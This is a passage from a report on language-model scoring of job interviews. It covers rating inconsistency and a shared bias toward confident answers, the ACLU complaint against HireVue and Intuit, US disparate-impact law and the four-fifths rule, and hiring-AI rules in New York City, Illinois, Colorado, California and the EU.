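Some models also gave the same answer different ratings when they scored it more than once. In its best run, GPT-5.4 gave every answer the same rating each time. In Claude Haiku 4.5's worst run, repeated ratings matched for only one answer in ten. An applicant near the cutoff could fail with one employer and pass with another that used the same model and prompt.

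When models disagree, applicants are less likely to be judged by a single norm. If five employers choose five models that often disagree, an applicant gets something closer to five separate chances. This is better than one shared scorer, though its fairness is questionable if some of those chances depend on random variation.

The audit has only one answer per question, so it can't show how the models would rank ten applicants who answered the same question. It also reports that identical answers received ratings two grades apart depending on the type of question, but each question had a different answer, so the gap could mean that the guide's answer about not knowing something was better than its answer to "Tell me about yourself". Because the audit has no human ratings, nobody can tell which model was right.

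The ratings also varied less than the disagreement suggests. About 77% were Leaning Hire, although most of the ratings came from the smaller and mid-sized models, which the audit sampled more often. If an employer required at least a Leaning Hire, 86% of the ratings would pass, compared with only 9% if it required a Hire. Under the stricter rule, most applicants who gave these answers would fail whichever model the employer chose.

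Most importantly, models can disagree about individual answers and still prefer the same style. All seven models that Kharchenko and colleagues tested scored confident answers above hedged ones, though by very different amounts. The second row of the table on five employers shows the effect of such a shared preference. Disagreement between models gives everyone more chances, but members of group B still fail at all five employers about five times as often as members of group A.

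### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

The best-known legal challenge to an automated interview concerns HireVue. According to Bommasani and colleagues, more than 60% of the 100 largest American companies used its algorithms in May 2023.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three other organisations, including Public Justice, filed a complaint against HireVue and the software company Intuit. They filed it on behalf of D.K., a deaf Indigenous woman whom Intuit had turned down for promotion, with Colorado's civil rights division and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination (Public Justice, 2025).

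D.K., who is deaf, already worked for Intuit in customer service. HR Dive reports that, according to the complaint, she had to take a HireVue video interview and asked for captions written by a person so she could follow the questions. She later received feedback to practise active listening. In an account for the ACLU of Oklahoma, she called the comment ignorant and deeply offensive.

According to New England Biz Law Update (2025), the complaint cites research in which speech recognition got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, and other studies that found worse results for non-white speakers, including Indigenous speakers of English. HireVue has denied the allegations, and no decision on the complaint appears to be public.

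Even a ruling for D.K. might have little bearing on self-presentation. Her strongest claims are that she needed captions and that software misheard her, and an employer can fix both problems without changing what it counts as a good answer. The comment about listening is more relevant because it treats a way of communicating as a lack of skill, much as the British interviewers did with Suhil.

The federal part of the case may also have become harder to pursue. JD Supra's *EEOC to Close All Pending Disparate Impact Investigations by September 30, 2025* reports that the EEOC no longer pursues charges that rest only on unequal results. The complaint also relies on disability law and Colorado law, so the case could still continue.

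### Adverse impact in numbers

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both deliberate discrimination and adverse impact, also called disparate impact. The Justice Department opinion *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) sets out the three steps of an adverse impact claim. The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes the unequal result. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

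The four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, is a common test for the first step. It uses the ratio

$$r = \frac{\text{pass rate of the group}}{\text{pass rate of the most successful group}}$$

and treats a value below 0.8 as a warning. The result depends heavily on the cutoff, as groups A and B show.

| Cutoff | Group A passes | Group B passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 89.4% | 78.1% | 0.87 |
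| 3.5 | 50.0% | 31.7% | 0.63 |
| 4.5 | 10.6% | 4.2% | 0.40 |

Every row has the same scorer and the same 0.38-point gap, but an employer with a low cutoff passes the test, while one that takes only the top few applicants fails it badly.

Small employers may never have enough applicants for the test to detect a difference. At the middle cutoff, the difference becomes statistically significant only with about 56 applicants in each group. At the highest cutoff, it takes nearly 130 in each group, even though the ratio is much worse.

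If half of the British applicants passed, the gap that Rao and colleagues found between British and Indian transcripts would give a ratio of about 0.32, which would easily fail the adverse impact test. The estimated effect of hedging on women gives a ratio of about 0.98, which would pass the test. Adverse impact law compares groups, so it doesn't help an individual who misses out on jobs by hedging.

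### National origin and accent

Title VII doesn't mention culture, first language or manner of speaking, so an applicant who loses points for crediting the team has to connect that habit to a protected group, usually through national origin or race. This could be difficult for Renard, the Polish sports teacher, because he would need figures for Polish applicants, and few employers interview enough Poles to produce them.

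Accent is more closely connected to national origin, and American courts have ruled on it. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), Manuel Fragante, an immigrant from the Philippines, got the top score on a written test for a clerk's job but did badly in the interview because of his accent. The appeals court said that an employer may hold an accent against someone only if it interferes materially with the job. Fragante still lost, because the clerk had to deal with the public and the court accepted that people would struggle to understand him.

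The same reasoning would make it hard to defend an audio model that marks down an answer's content because of the speaker's accent, as in the University of Washington's test. That reasoning helps an applicant less if they have a standard accent but tell a story in an unfamiliar order.

Federal guidance on national origin discrimination is also shrinking. National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to withdraw its 1980 guidelines on the subject, which presume that rules requiring English at work can be unlawful. Constangy's *The Big Ten* links the plan to President Trump's 2025 declaration that English is the official language of the United States.

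### The job-relevance defence

An employer accused of adverse impact can defend a criterion by showing that it relates to the job. A company hiring salespeople could cite the link Kleinmann and Klehe found between self-promotion and performance, but one hiring mail sorters would have a much weaker case for scoring self-promotion. This problem is more visible when a language model does the scoring, because the criteria are in a written prompt that an applicant's lawyer could ask to see.

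The third step may be easier for applicants to meet with software than with human interviewers. An employer can use the software to score the same transcripts again without the storytelling criterion and see whether the gap narrows, while interviewers can't forget their preference for STAR stories and rate the same applicants again. The applicant would still have to show that the new scores identify good workers equally well.

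The Justice Department now wants a much easier standard for employers. In a June 2026 opinion, it said the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressure employers to make decisions by race. It concluded that selection procedures are "presumptively job-related" and that adverse impact should create liability only when it suggests deliberate discrimination. Under that reading, almost any employer could justify scoring self-promotion, since confident communication is plausibly useful in most jobs.

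It is unclear whether judges will agree. Epstein Becker Green, an employment law firm, wrote that no court had yet addressed the department's reading and that Congress had not changed the law. Husch Blackwell, another firm, reports that former EEOC leaders criticised the opinion for relying on a concurrence that Justice Scalia wrote alone. They also noted that the Supreme Court has applied the two parts of Title VII for years without finding a conflict with the Constitution.

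The EEOC may soon withdraw the 1978 guidelines. National Law Review reported that the agency planned to do so in November 2026, effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawal would remove the agency's version of the four-fifths rule and its instructions for proving that a test is job-related. It would not change Title VII, so applicants could still sue, and states could still enforce their own laws.

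### What local and European rules require

Several places have rules specifically for automated hiring, but only New York City requires a regular audit of group gaps.

| Place | Main duties of employers | Groups in a required audit |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent audit, published results, notice to applicants | Sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of them |
| Illinois | Notice, and no use of AI with a discriminatory effect | No audit required |
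| Colorado, from January 2027 | Notice, records and human review | No audit required |
| California | No discriminatory effect, and records kept for four years | No audit required |
| European Union | Human oversight and information for applicants | No fixed list |

New York's Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit employers from using a tool that fails its audit. Employers also have some discretion to decide whether the law covers them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found this discretion had limited the law's effect. The city's guidance appears to let auditors combine data from several employers, which made the gaps in the pymetrics data disappear.

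Since 2020, Illinois has required employers to explain AI analysis of video interviews and get the applicant's consent. Its Human Rights Act has also covered the discriminatory effects of AI in hiring since January 2026, even if the employer didn't intend them. An applicant could use the act to challenge a gap between applicants of different national origins, but would first have to find out that the gap exists.

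Colorado went furthest with its 2024 law, but repealed it before it took effect. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) explains that the state moved from preventing discrimination towards transparency. The replacement applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*. Human review could help someone like Luis, whose interviewer never asked how his story ended, but only if the reviewer doesn't judge answers by the same standard as the software.

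California's rules come closest to addressing style. Its employment regulations permit discrimination based on accent only if the accent materially interferes with the job, much as the court said in Fragante's case. Since October 2025, they have also explicitly applied the state's discrimination law to automated systems. They don't require employers to test for bias, but an employer that has tested can use the results in its defence.

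The EU's AI Act classes software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Developers must check their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and the data must suit the geographical and behavioural setting in which employers will use the system. A regulator could cite that requirement to question a scorer trained on American interviews and sold in Norway. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, so the start date depends on whether that proposal is adopted.

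### Whether an audit would find a cultural gap

New York's audit could find a cultural gap only if it also appeared as a gap by race or sex. Suppose 50% of white applicants pass. Half of the Asian applicants grew up speaking English and also pass at 50%, while the other half learned it later and pass at 34%. The overall Asian pass rate is 42%, which is 0.84 times the white rate, so the audit would not flag a problem. The pass rate for those who learned English later is 0.68 times the white rate.

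The audit would not show applicants like Renard as a separate group. If 5% of the white applicants were Polish and passed half as often as the rest, the white pass rate would fall from 50% to 48.75%, and every other group would look slightly better by comparison.

The city's method can also understate the gap at competitive employers. For tools that produce a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If groups A and B are the same size, about 59% of A and 41% of B score above it, for a ratio of 0.68. If an employer advances only applicants with at least 4.5 points, the ratio falls to 0.40.

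Asking applicants for their first language and where they grew up would help, but many might not answer, and few positions attract enough speakers of any one language for a reliable comparison. A matched test avoids both problems because it needs no information about the applicant, but none of these laws requires such a test.
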